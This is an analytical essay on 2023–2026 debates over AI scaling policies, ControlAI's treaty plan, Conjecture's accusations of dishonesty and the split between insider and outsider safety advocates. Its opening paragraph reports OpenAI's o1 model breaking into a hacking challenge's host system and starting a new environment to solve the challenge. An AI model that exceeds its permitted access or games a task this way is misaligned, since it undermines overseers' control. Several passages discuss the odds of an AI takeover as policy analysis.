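Miotti illustrated the second rule with a hacking exercise that OpenAI had reported the month before. OpenAI's o1 model found that the challenge was broken, gained access to the system hosting it, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. The model never left the server, and Miotti acknowledged that people disagreed about whether this was a breakout. He wanted outside inspectors to settle such questions.

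The third rule is the strictest. Miotti believed developers could in principle prove limits on what a general model would do, but he said nobody had yet done it. Read literally, the rule would have taken ordinary chatbots off the market if their developers could not rule out a listed danger. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that ControlAI opposed only superintelligence, not AI development as a whole.

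Companies would also need separate licences for training, computing power and applications, as the futurist David Wood noted on his blog dw2. Wood thought the list of measures was as good a starting point as any he had seen, but warned that a change it did not cover might still produce a catastrophically dangerous system. Miotti proposed a partial answer for models that become more capable without using more computing power, in which regulators would test AI on the same jobs as human remote workers and treat a model that did better as if it had crossed the computing limit.

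The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre, to slow down anyone who cheats. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10^27 operations to train and the largest legal data centre can perform 10^19 per second. An illegal run there would take just over three years, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice it. If the owner smuggled in enough chips to make the centre ten times as fast, the run would take under four months.

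National regulators would enforce the rules and could shut down projects and dissolve companies. An international commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that each country was complying. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too risky for private companies and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. GUARD was the successor to the MAGIC project that Miotti and Wasil had proposed in 2023.

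Miotti was critical of the companies' own plans. As he saw it, they intended to keep building superintelligence and see what happened, with part of the budget set aside for safety research. This was unfair to the published frameworks, which did specify points at which a company would stop, though his criticism was fairer if read as a complaint that none of them explained how to control a superintelligence. Miotti also argued that one company's solution would not bind its rivals, and that competition and accidents would defeat even well-meaning developers. The Seoul pledges partly addressed the first of these arguments, since many companies made the same promise, but nobody had the power to enforce it.

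It would be harder to ensure that governments kept to such a treaty. One critic, considering how the plan would work in China, doubted its assumption that national regulators could be independent. Local officials might protect a laboratory that brought their region growth and prestige, much as some once under-reported air pollution. A company might train several models below the limit and merge them. As China learned to make its own advanced chips, it would also have less to lose by leaving the treaty. The critic still thought agreement was possible, and suggested copying the arrangement in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside state agencies that are not independent of the Communist Party. The critic also thought the United States might currently be the larger obstacle.

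ControlAI has since put national laws first. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks citizens and organisations to lobby their own lawmakers, in the hope that enough countries will act to make a treaty possible. The ControlAI brief for officials retains the three rules in the table and adds a safety board that would define the licensing thresholds. (In the American version, ControlAI garbles the rule on unbounded AI, so that it literally permits a system only if nobody can make a safety case for it.)

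### *The Compendium*

*A Narrow Path* offers little to an official who doubts that AI could cause extinction. In *The Compendium*, published at about the same time, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues tried to explain to readers with no technical background why it could. Miotti was one of the five authors, so *The Compendium* was more a companion to ControlAI's plan than independent support for it. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that *The Compendium* was a team project and that he had probably not contributed the most.

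Leahy and his co-authors wanted to stop the race to AGI, which may differ little in practice from stopping before superintelligence. They expected AGI to do AI research as well as people can and so to lead quickly to superintelligence, and Miotti's comparison with remote workers would cover a model at about the same stage. In their summary, they call for global governance capable of ending the race, but don't specify how long a ban would last or which body would enforce it.

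On company policies, they largely repeated Miotti and Wasil's objections about the burden of proof and enforcement, and called the approach "reactive". They also complained that companies could amend their own rules at will, citing Anthropic's policy as an example.

A sympathetic reader correctly objected that scaling policies are proactive, since Anthropic defines a safety level and its tests before any model reaches it. The reader agreed that the lack of a route to enforcement was a problem, but thought a reasonable company should revise its policy as evidence came in, so that any eventual law would copy the best version. The reader also found the section on extinction badly argued. In MIRI's later treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues took more account of doubters by asking how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

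### After the deadline

At least five of the 16 original signatories seem to have missed the February 2025 deadline. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from later that year or after lists twelve developers with published policies. One of them, the coding company Magic, was not an original signatory, so at most eleven of the 16 could have published in time. Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026. More companies had joined the pledge by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

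It is easier to check whether a company has published a document than whether it has done what it promised, as an earlier set of pledges had shown. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises made to the American government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

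Nine of the companies the researchers scored also signed in Seoul, where they again promised to invest in protecting their model weights. Four of those nine (Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Meta) had scored zero on weight protection. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have had good security but kept it private. They blamed the White House for not creating a way to monitor the earlier pledges. In Seoul the companies did promise to report publicly on their progress, except where the details were dangerous or too commercially sensitive.

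*The Compendium* criticizes companies for amending their own rules, and the same criticism applies to the Seoul text. The signatories reserved the right to change their "approaches" if they published their reasons, and those approaches include the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause alone in February 2026, it explained its reasons at length, so it arguably followed the procedure agreed in Seoul while abandoning much of what it had promised there. The text does not name anyone to decide whether a company has broken the pledge.

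## Conjecture's charge of dishonesty and the replies

Eight days before the Bletchley Park summit, two of Conjecture's founders accused people who supported scaling policies of lying. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) described conversations with safety researchers, investors, politicians and company leaders, and wrote that too many of them admitted privately that AGI development ought to stop but would not say so in public. Unlike ControlAI, which had attacked the contents of the policies, the essay attacked the honesty of the people promoting them.

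Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people in the AI safety community believe that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies if the world doesn't stop.
2. They think a stop is politically impossible and that asking for one would cost them credibility. In public they promote what seems achievable, most recently scaling policies.
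3. Politicians, journalists and the public conclude that the experts see an acceptable way to keep scaling, and that only a small minority wants to stop.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the speaker's intentions.
5. Safety people do this to gain influence, so they are lying for personal gain.
6. Honesty would also work better, because each respected person who calls for a stop makes it easier for others to do the same.

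Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had set up ARC Evals. They called his "the loudest silence" and wrote that companies were using his policies to "safety-wash" scaling, meaning to make risky development look acceptable. They added that anyone who privately wanted a stop could prove them wrong by saying so publicly, and they drafted a press release for Christiano's centre and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to issue. Their evidence was mostly private conversations with people they did not name, so readers could not check how many conversations there had been or what anyone had said.

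### Amodei's remark

In the essay, Leahy and Alfour made one checkable claim, which was that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the company's policy to present a moratorium as "the most extreme version of an extreme position". Amodei was speaking 18 days earlier in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), an interview with one chapter on pausing AI and another on Anthropic's policy. He did call pausing extreme there, so the paraphrase is fair.

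But the remark is poor evidence of dishonesty. When asked about pausing, Amodei openly disagreed with it. His words support the complaint that companies were using scaling policies to make a moratorium seem like a fringe idea, but they do not show that he secretly favoured one. He has since repeated the opinion. A reader commenting on a later interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, noted that he was "not at all an advocate" of pausing, and contrasted this with Anthropic's March 2023 statement of its views, which allowed that halting AI progress might be necessary.

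### What the supporters of scaling policies believed

Christiano replied in a LessWrong comment that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often told people that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. He linked to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which he had written the week before because several people had asked for his opinion.

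That post comes fairly close to what Leahy and Alfour wanted. Christiano wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until developers were better prepared. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies. But he considered such a pause unlikely without clearer evidence, and he shared Karnofsky's doubts about halting large training runs in only some countries. For the time being, he thought a company could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to danger.

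Christiano had also made his estimate of the danger public. According to Eric Neyman, who worked for him, ControlAI's advertising truck in London showed a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. Leahy advised ControlAI, so he was helping a campaign that publicised Christiano's fears at about the time he accused Christiano of silence. Christiano had given less prominence to his view that a pause would be safer.

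Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy went further in *We're Not Ready*, published later the same week. He wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." His pause would stop work on more capable general models, the best chips for training them and more efficient methods. It would lift only when developers could take another step at negligible risk, then resume before the next step, and this cycle might last for decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if such AI arrived soon and on something like the current course. He would probably have welcomed a US law against training runs larger than those at the time, but he thought a weakly enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would do harm.

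Evan Hubinger of Anthropic commented on the essay that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years if he had one. He still rejected the demand that everyone say publicly that AI should pause, because he did not think a generic pause was good government policy. He drew a comparison with climate change, arguing that a button that halved the world's consumption would probably solve the problem, but that pressuring scientists to call for lower consumption had hurt their cause.

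Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the essay "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial", and disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups it criticised. He doubted that the people Leahy and Alfour had in mind believed the statement attributed to them. He distinguished stopping larger training runs from stopping all progress in AI, which would mostly mean shutting down chipmakers such as Nvidia. He said many people thought the first was of doubtful value and the second extremely hard to achieve. If he were running the United States, he said, he would slow scaling considerably but mainly impose safety standards resembling scaling policies, because international coordination was weak. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, replied that anyone running the United States would be very well placed to seek that coordination, and could not get it without saying what they wanted.

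The "more than 10%" in the essay's first step was also a problem, because someone with Greenblatt's or Christiano's estimates could sincerely deny that the world must stop or face a risk above 10%, and still prefer that it stopped. Greenblatt guessed that the overall risk was about 35%, but thought that good scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring it below 5%, partly by forcing a stop when one was needed. Christiano believed that a very good policy could cut the risk tenfold. A cut of that size would reduce the 10–20% chance of a takeover that he gave in the video to 1–2%.

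| Person | View of stopping in a better world | Risk they gave publicly | What they supported in practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | An immediate pause would be safest | 10–20% chance of an AI takeover | Scaling policies, followed by regulation |
| Karnofsky | Would pause the whole world now | 10–90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI | Scaling policies, followed by stricter regulation |
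| Hubinger | Would stop AGI progress for 50 years | No figure in this exchange | Scaling policies |
| Greenblatt | Would slow scaling considerably | About 35%, or under 5% with enforced scaling policies | Safety standards resembling scaling policies |
| Amodei | Called a pause an extreme position | 10–25% chance of a catastrophe for civilisation | Anthropic's policy |

The essay's claim about private beliefs therefore holds in a looser form. Three of the best-known defenders of scaling policies said they would stop or pause AI if they could do so by decree. Seth Herd, another commenter, reported hearing much the same from most serious people in AI safety, who thought that everything should be shut down but can't be, and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely. Herd considered these beliefs consistent and honest, but thought they left people unsure what to ask for in public.

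Christiano's and Karnofsky's posts meet the essay's demand more than they refute its charge. Both men confirmed that they would prefer a world that paused. They did so about a month after ARC Evals had presented scaling policies to the public, because people kept asking where they stood. Karnofsky gave this as a reason for writing. He worried that his lack of active advocacy might be "confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support", which is close to the essay's complaint.

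However, the charge fails as an accusation against Christiano personally. He wrote his post before the essay came out, he had already given alarming estimates on video, and Leahy and Alfour cited no occasion when he had denied wanting a pause. They could fairly criticize his emphasis, since he had promoted scaling policies more loudly than his preference for stopping.

### Whether the emphasis misled people

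Two days after the essay, ARC Evals dropped the phrase "pragmatic middle ground" in response to readers' worries. Greenblatt had defended the phrase in the comments, arguing that a middle ground can exist alongside better options. Joe Collman, a commenter who agreed with much of the essay, objected that the phrase still suggested, without argument, that a pause was not a sensible aim. Greenblatt then partly withdrew his defence and said it would have been better if ARC Evals had noted that its conclusion wasn't entirely obvious.

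It is harder to show that officials were misled. Leahy and Alfour wrote that people had repeatedly told them they were a minority and that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to continue. They did not identify anyone who had changed a decision as a result.

Oliver Habryka offered a related public example from a US Senate hearing, where Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about the risk from AGI. One was Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American government. Matheny began his answer with "I don't know", called the question difficult, and then recommended audits and controls on computing power. Habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs.

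Another commenter, Arthur Conmy, replied that the senator had been asking when AGI would arrive, not how dangerous it was. Ben Pace checked the exchange and found that Peters had asked about "apocalyptic" risks, and that the other two witnesses had understood him and played the idea down. Pace concluded that Matheny had avoided the question, which he considered hiding a belief rather than lying about it. Conmy mostly came round to this view. The example has two weaknesses: Habryka was guessing at Matheny's private opinion, and the question had nothing to do with scaling policies.

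Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate that May is a similar case. A senator quoted his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. He said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Altman was evasive, but he could hardly have hidden his opinion from the senator, who had already quoted it.

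In the comments under Leahy and Alfour's essay, Eli Tyre described talking to a number of people in AI policy a few months earlier, while evaluating a grant. Many of them argued for regulation on the grounds that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Tyre said they believed this, but thought most of them were more worried about AI taking over and didn't say so because it sounded outlandish. Tyre did not call this lying, since politicians and advisers leave things unsaid all the time, but still thought it a sad outcome if nearly everyone in a position to warn a government decided not to.

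Tyre also said the habit spread through established policy staff, who feared that newcomers with an extreme message would "poison the well", leading officials to dismiss a better-prepared proposal six months later because it reminded them of the first one. As an example, Siméon Campos wrote that in March 2023, just before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, one of the most senior people in the field was saying the letter was stupid and would make later policy work much harder.

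### The dialogue on integrity

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a written conversation between habryka and OliviaJ from November 2023, is the fullest account from people close to policy work. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and then moved to Washington. She once made much the same complaint as the essay, but had grown more sympathetic to people who deal with the government.

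She had heard second-hand of one congressional office that took a person less seriously after they mentioned the risk of human extinction. An AI takeover also takes a long time to explain. In meetings she was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to terrorists and foreign adversaries, which were real concerns and closer to the policies she was recommending. Yet she accepted that people like her were "systematically misleading people about how worried we are". Part of the problem was tone, because someone who calls for a balance between innovation and safety doesn't sound as if they think everyone might die.

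Habryka sympathised with people who struggled to explain their fears but not with those who concealed their connections. He had heard from several people in Washington that members of the effective altruism movement recruited one another into important policy jobs and asked each other to play down how well they knew each other. A few people outside Washington had also asked OliviaJ to understate their friendship if questioned about it. Habryka feared that if the public discovered a network its members had hidden, nobody would trust them again.

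This evidence is limited: it comes from two people, much of it is hearsay, and it concerns fears of extinction and personal ties more than support for scaling policies. But OliviaJ was describing her own conduct and had no wish to defend Conjecture, so her admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous conversations in the essay. MIRI later made a similar claim about pragmatic organisations in its 2024 communications strategy. People in AI policy probably did commonly understate their fears, though nobody has measured how often.

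### Whether it was lying

Most critics focused on the word "lying". Filan pointed out that he took iron supplements once a week and rarely mentioned it. People who met him would wrongly assume he didn't take them, but nobody would call him a liar. Speakers are expected to volunteer what matters to a conversation, not everything they know. The example is a reason to narrow the essay's definition of lying, but it does not excuse someone who advises a government on AI and omits a fear of extinction, because that fear is plainly relevant.

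The essay appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, credited to Leahy and "Gabe" (Alfour). One commenter there drew a comparison with the minimum wage, arguing that a campaigner who would like $20 an hour can honestly ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass, unless they conceal their preference for $20 elsewhere. In the same way, the commenter argued, a person can think that a perfect society would pause and that scaling policies are the best thing to ask for in this one.

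The comparison shows that supporting a second-best policy is not deceitful, but it does not answer all of the essay's complaints. A campaigner would be misleading people by calling $20 an extreme demand while privately wanting it, or by letting lawmakers believe that $15 was all workers needed. Listeners also know that campaigners for higher wages would usually accept more, whereas in 2023 few officials could have guessed that someone presenting a company's scaling policy would rather have shut down the whole field.

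Alfour defended the definition in a follow-up essay, *on lies and liars*, which defines a lie as "anti-information", anything a person communicates that predictably makes others more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Under this definition, a lie can be an omission or an accident. Even an honest person can lie consistently by repeating arguments their group has developed to protect itself from criticism. Alfour allowed some exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, or keeping one's private life private.

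Readers also found problems with *on lies and liars*. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, one asked who is supposed to be able to predict that a statement will mislead. The commenter argued that it can't be the speaker, because then nobody could lie by accident, or the listeners, because they would allow for the effect and not be misled. Another challenged Alfour to list the five political opinions that would get him into the most trouble, arguing that keeping them to himself would be a lie of omission. A third had signed confidentiality agreements and could not see which answer would count as honest when the full one would reveal a secret.

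The larger difficulty is that Leahy and Alfour defined lying in two ways. Their first definition is hiding a belief in a predictably misleading way, regardless of intention. A page later, they define lying for personal gain as saying things "whose main purpose" is to give a false impression, in order to win influence. Most people would call the second deceit, but establishing it requires evidence of what the speaker was trying to do. The essay's evidence, if accepted, mostly shows lying in the first sense, while its title and moral force depend on the second.

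Collman accepted much of the essay but thought the phrase "for personal gain" was silly. He argued that an adviser may want influence in order to save the world, and that by the essay's reasoning anything useful a well-meaning person does would be selfish. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that influence is still a personal gain, because it serves the adviser's own idea of the good and not everyone's. Alfour similarly distinguished actions that help everyone, such as raising standards of debate, from those that mainly strengthen the person who takes them. Collman answered that benefiting from an action doesn't prove that the benefit was the motive. He also applied the essay's test to the essay itself, arguing that most readers would take "lying for personal gain" to mean selfishness, so if that impression was false, the phrase was predictably misleading.

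Neyman, who had already objected to ControlAI's truck, thought that nobody should accuse an opponent of bad faith without very strong evidence. He argued that if one side treats everything the other says as a calculated move, the two can no longer learn from each other. He pointed out that the essay had very little evidence about Christiano's motives.

### Whether candour would have worked better

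Leahy and Alfour conceded that honesty can reduce a person's influence in the short term, but expected it to gain more time than any scaling policy would. A later EA Forum post, *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, similarly argues against saying something weaker than one believes in the hope of shifting opinion gradually. OliviaJ offered some evidence about the effects of openness from Politico's exposure of the effective altruists' network in Washington, which she thought had so far done very little to block their work.

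One commenter, 307th, thought insiders had the opposite effect from the one the essay described. Leahy regularly cited the heads of AI companies when he warned of extinction, and 307th argued that he could do so only because people who took the risk seriously ran those companies. If Meta and Nvidia had led the field, their executives might have dismissed the subject as science fiction. Another commenter replied that progress might have been slower without OpenAI and its rivals, and that scientists would have raised the alarm anyway once the models became impressive.

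ControlAI's treatment of Amodei shows a different drawback of candour. He had put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" at 10–25%. As a commenter on the dialogue pointed out, ControlAI's Twitter banner turned this into a one in four chance of human extinction, taking the top of his range and replacing catastrophe with extinction. Another commenter argued that using his estimate against scaling policies gave other executives a reason to keep theirs private. Several people replied that executives should state such beliefs however their opponents use them. They were right about the executives' duty, but the essay's strategy depended on many people choosing to speak, and a campaign that punished the frankest of them made speaking less attractive.

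Conjecture had also favoured discretion when it suited its plans. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka recounted that Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy with the company harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture, but agreed from her time there that the company often left things out knowing this would mislead people. Someone who had joined ControlAI's campaign on the lookout for dishonesty spoke better of its director, Andrea Miotti. This person wrote that the campaign's staff had constantly asked whether what they were saying was true, and that standards in Washington were much lower.

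### The reception

LessWrong scores posts and comments by readers' votes, giving more weight to those of established users. The essay has a score of 30, compared with 133 for Christiano's reply and 103 and 135 for two of Greenblatt's critical comments. Members of the Alignment Forum, a companion site for safety researchers, gave the essay a total of −21. These were the people the essay accused, so their votes are hardly neutral, and the scores don't show whether voters disliked the tone or disagreed with the argument.

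The comments suggest that much of the negative response was to the essay's tone. Tyre agreed with almost all of the content and disputed the framing. Even Greenblatt thought that people and organisations, especially AI companies, should state their views on the risk clearly. On the EA Forum, a reader complained that by far the most popular comment addressed the essay's rhetoric and not its subject. OliviaJ was also disappointed that so few people had discussed whether they ought to be more open about their fears, although she disliked the accusations of lying and cowardice as much as other commenters did. Her dialogue with Habryka made many of the same criticisms of people in AI policy, along with several criticisms of Conjecture, and has a score of 135.

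## How insider and outsider advocates divided

People who feared advanced AI were arguing about whether to work with the companies or campaign against them before any company had a scaling policy. Holly Elmore made the case for campaigning in September 2023, during an organised debate on the EA Forum about pausing AI. She called working within a system "inside game" and pressuring it from outside "outside game", and thought that people in AI safety had barely tried the outside game. In her view, they once had a good excuse, because politicians and the public dismissed the danger as science fiction, which left the people building AI as the main audience. She thought this excuse no longer held after ChatGPT.

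### Elmore's two views of the insiders

Elmore argued that the two approaches help each other, citing animal welfare, the cause she had worked on before. A meat producer is more willing to agree on reforms with a moderate group if a more radical one might otherwise break into its farms at night and film the animals. The Good Food Institute could celebrate Tyson Foods' investment in lab-grown meat while the Humane League campaigned against the same company. Elmore expected the evaluators at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center to benefit similarly. They had to worry about companies refusing them access to models, but under enough public pressure the companies might beg them to run tests.

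She was therefore offering to help the people who were about to publish the case for scaling policies, though she already distrusted the arrangement they worked under. She thought the public could not understand why anyone would help build a technology they considered dangerous, and that people who depended on the companies for access or a salary would come to share the companies' views. If nothing changed, she predicted, the safety community would keep helping the companies and never get most of the influence it hoped for in return.

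Others also distrusted Elmore. Since April, people had repeatedly told her that confrontational campaigners would make the companies stop cooperating with everyone in AI safety. Those warnings began five months before Anthropic published its policy, so the policy cannot have started the division.

By early 2024 Elmore was harsher. In her interview with The Inside View, she compared AI safety in San Francisco's technology world to climate activists and oil executives who "dated and went to parties together". She granted that it had once seemed sensible for worried people to join the companies' safety teams, but said the companies had "captured the people who cared about it" as a result. She found their new belief in building first and testing afterwards suspiciously convenient.

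According to Elmore, some organisations that the public assumed were against a pause did not oppose one privately. She said their staff asked her not to confront the companies because some other organisation needed to stay on good terms with them. She named nobody, so her account is hard to check. If it is true, some of the apparent opposition to pause advocacy came from a wish to protect relationships with the companies.

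### Hubinger and Colbourn

In an exchange on the EA Forum in October 2023, two people with nearly the same fears about AI disagreed about scaling policies. Greg Colbourn's *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (2023) called for an indefinite global stop to frontier AI development. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Colbourn expected AGI within five years, put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 90%, and considered responsible scaling "basically an oxymoron when AGI is so close".

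Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied the next day that he put the chance of doom at about 80%. He still considered a global stop unworkable and preferred scaling policies that governments would enforce. He wanted pause advocates to push companies to write good policies immediately, so that governments could turn them into law.

They differed first over how much time was left. Hubinger did not think the models of 2023 were dangerous, and was confident that developers could scale by at least a couple of orders of magnitude, or about a hundredfold, before the world was at risk. Colbourn answered that this would take only a couple of years. He had cited estimates that computing power for the largest training runs was growing 4.2 times a year and that better methods added another factor of 2.5. Together, these would multiply effective compute by 10.5 in one year and about 110 in two. On those figures,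 Hubinger's margin would last until late 2025, and governments would have to write and enforce the law before then.

Colbourn saw no reason to go "right down to the wire" with tests, and doubted that anyone could recognise a nearly dangerous model in time. Hubinger did not want to rely on ordinary tests either. He wanted companies to have to show that they understood their models before continuing, which is much harder than failing to find a dangerous ability. Later in October 2023, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* that developers were unlikely to be able to make such a safety case within five years, so requiring one would be close to a ban. If Greenblatt was right, Hubinger's strict scaling policy would have had much the same effect as the stop Colbourn wanted, once Hubinger's rule applied.

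The two men disagreed most about the companies' motives. Colbourn thought that a company mainly trying to reduce the risk would have stopped already, and suggested that Anthropic was accepting the danger for "a few tens of $Bs of extra profit". Hubinger took this personally and called it bad faith. Colbourn apologised and said he had meant the companies, which he thought were after money and power. Hubinger replied that this was why people should press them for good policies. Colbourn saw the policies as part of the companies' "business as usual", and said that from the outside they looked "very close to safetywashing".

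Hubinger and Colbourn both suspected that companies were greedy, but they drew opposite conclusions. A written promise gives critics something to hold greedy companies to, but it also lets those companies look responsible while they continue development. Anthropic's promise did both. It reassured people for more than two years, and when the company removed it in 2026, critics could point to the exact words that had been deleted.

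Hubinger also could not see what it would mean to pause without a condition for resuming, like those in a scaling policy. Colbourn proposed as a condition a worldwide consensus of experts that continuing was safe, or failing that, a global democratic mandate. Hubinger thought this was unachievable and perhaps undesirable, because he did not trust the median voter to judge whether more scaling was safe. Colbourn expected the public to be more cautious than the experts, and thought governments could agree to an unconditional pause if they properly understood the danger.

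Akash Wasil, who would soon co-author ControlAI's paper against scaling policies, tried to find common ground. He wrote that if the policies' supporters were saying that governments should be able to order a company to stop, he would probably still prefer to stop immediately but would be "much more sympathetic". Hubinger said this was definitely his position, and he believed Anthropic and ARC shared it. Wasil asked where either had said so publicly.

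Less than two weeks later, ARC Evals added to its post that scaling policies were not a substitute for regulation. ControlAI published its attack within days of that change. If ARC Evals had included this statement from the beginning, Wasil would have had one fewer reason to object, though he and Miotti had several others.

Wasil also asked what should happen if one company's model showed signs of escaping human control while several rivals were only months behind. Hubinger answered that the leader would have to stop until it could show that it understood its model. If it could not, the others would catch up and have to stop at the same point. This approach works only if every company is under the same rule and somebody enforces it. It is therefore an argument for a law and gives little support to voluntary policies, and Hubinger would probably have agreed.

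### Habryka and Greenblatt between the camps

Many people belonged to neither camp, including Oliver Habryka and Greenblatt. In their conversation, both wanted companies to write down when they would stop, but neither trusted Anthropic's existing policy to make the company stop when it mattered. Habryka compared the policy to an IOU because Anthropic had put off defining ASL-4, the level at which he thought the crucial decisions would arise.

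Greenblatt thought there was about a 60% chance that Anthropic would follow through within two years by producing tests for ASL-4 and reasonably specific safeguards, assuming that no model reached ASL-3 in the meantime. Habryka roughly agreed with the figure but was more troubled by the 40% chance that it would not. In that case, he said, the policy would have persuaded people to stop criticising Anthropic for building dangerous AI, and won it the support of leading people in AI safety, in return for something it never delivered. Anthropic eventually published thresholds for ASL-4 but never clearly defined the safeguards.

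Habryka's deeper worry was that careers in AI safety were coming to depend on the companies building AGI. He believed that most people in the field already worked for these companies, and he expected outsiders' opinions to count for less as that share grew. Eventually, so many jobs and reputations would depend on getting along with the companies that nobody could effectively withdraw their support. He objected in 2023 partly because he thought it might be too late by the time Anthropic's policy had proved hollow.

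Greenblatt also found it "scary" that so many safety researchers worked for the companies, but he was more hopeful. He thought that some people inside Anthropic sincerely wanted a good policy, and that they, the company's trustees and ARC Evals would hold the company to account. Outsiders could withhold full endorsement until Anthropic had defined ASL-4. He also suggested that employees write down in advance what would make them resign loudly, and share the list with like-minded colleagues. Otherwise they might keep putting off resigning by telling themselves that they would lose their influence if they left.

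Like a scaling policy, the list committed an employee in advance to act if a specified condition was met. It has the same weakness, because an employee can revise the list as easily as a company can revise its policy.

Greenblatt later wrote that he had become somewhat more cynical. He wished he had said clearly in 2023 that companies probably would not pause alone, and that the hope for voluntary policies was that they would build agreement and encourage work on safeguards. He no longer expected companies to commit to tests that were hard to cheat, but he thought they might at least agree to let an outside reviewer see their internal evidence and publish a judgement of the risk. His view of the companies was now closer to that of the pause groups, though he did not advocate a pause.

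### Seventeen interviews

A wider set of opinions comes from McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study for the research organisation FAR AI. Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Both sides of the quarrel appear in the answers:

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
| --- | --- |
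| Being too insular | 8 |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into existence | 5 |
| Pushing views that were too extreme or strange | 4 |
| Being too cosy with those companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

Three interviewees spoke against a pause and only one in favour. Each count covers only the people who raised a point, and McLean warns that the rest did not necessarily disagree with it. He chose the 17 interviewees for their seniority and variety, and partly because he could reach them, so they are not a representative sample. Several criticised MIRI, which was by then seeking an international halt, but nobody from MIRI was available. If McLean had spoken to three of its staff, the count would probably have been four to three in favour of a pause.

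The answers are more useful for showing what people in the field thought of its closeness to the companies. Adam Gleave wanted more safety researchers independent of corporate interests, for example in academia, and thought they should not be afraid to criticise companies that did too little for safety. Daniel Filan thought that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. He still accepted that a movement needs some insiders, and found it hard to tell which approach worked better.

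Only Hubinger's complaint, as McLean reports it, concerned scaling policies directly. He thought Conjecture was damaging public outreach by attacking sensible proposals for not going far enough. David Krueger, by contrast, worried that people in AI safety were too afraid of dramatic language such as "AI might take over", which he thought communicated the danger clearly.

Since the interviews began six months before Anthropic's policy and McLean combined the results, they cannot show whether opinion divided further afterwards.

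### What the quarrel added

The division had causes older than scaling policies, including the companies' own history. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, so people who shared a fear of AI ended up both inside and outside the companies. Remmelt (2025), in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, puts most of the blame on events before 2023, arguing that the worst damage came from scaling GPT models quickly "under a safety guise" and then starting a safety-minded competitor, and that Anthropic's later actions were less harmful. Even in this hostile and openly one-sided essay, Remmelt does not treat scaling policies as the point where things went wrong.

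There is also little evidence from funding that the policies caused a split. Elmore was still raising money for her own salary when she wrote her case for campaigning, before the quarrel over scaling policies. PauseAI then operated in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 in total over about three years, and in 2026 it was asking the safety community for funds because its money would run out in October. Pause advocacy was short of money both before and after the quarrel, so the shortage isn't evidence that the quarrel drove donors away. In 2024 Colbourn accepted a €10,000 bet that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027, and planned to give the stake to PauseAI.

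Researchers' careers are better evidence of a widening gap, but again the policies were at most one influence. Pay, computing power and access to the best models gave researchers reasons to join the companies whether or not the companies had promised to pause. McLean adds that contracts limited what some of them could say about an employer even after they left. A good scaling policy could make such a job easier to defend, as Habryka feared, but he gave no example of anyone who joined Anthropic because of its policy.

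The policies made the argument more bitter. Until September 2023, insiders and outsiders could see themselves as doing different jobs for the same cause, as Elmore had suggested. Then governments began to consider scaling policies as a model, and one side's success could now mean the other's defeat. Within weeks, ControlAI was campaigning against a proposal that Hubinger considered the best hope of a pause, and Conjecture's founders were accusing the proposal's supporters of lying.

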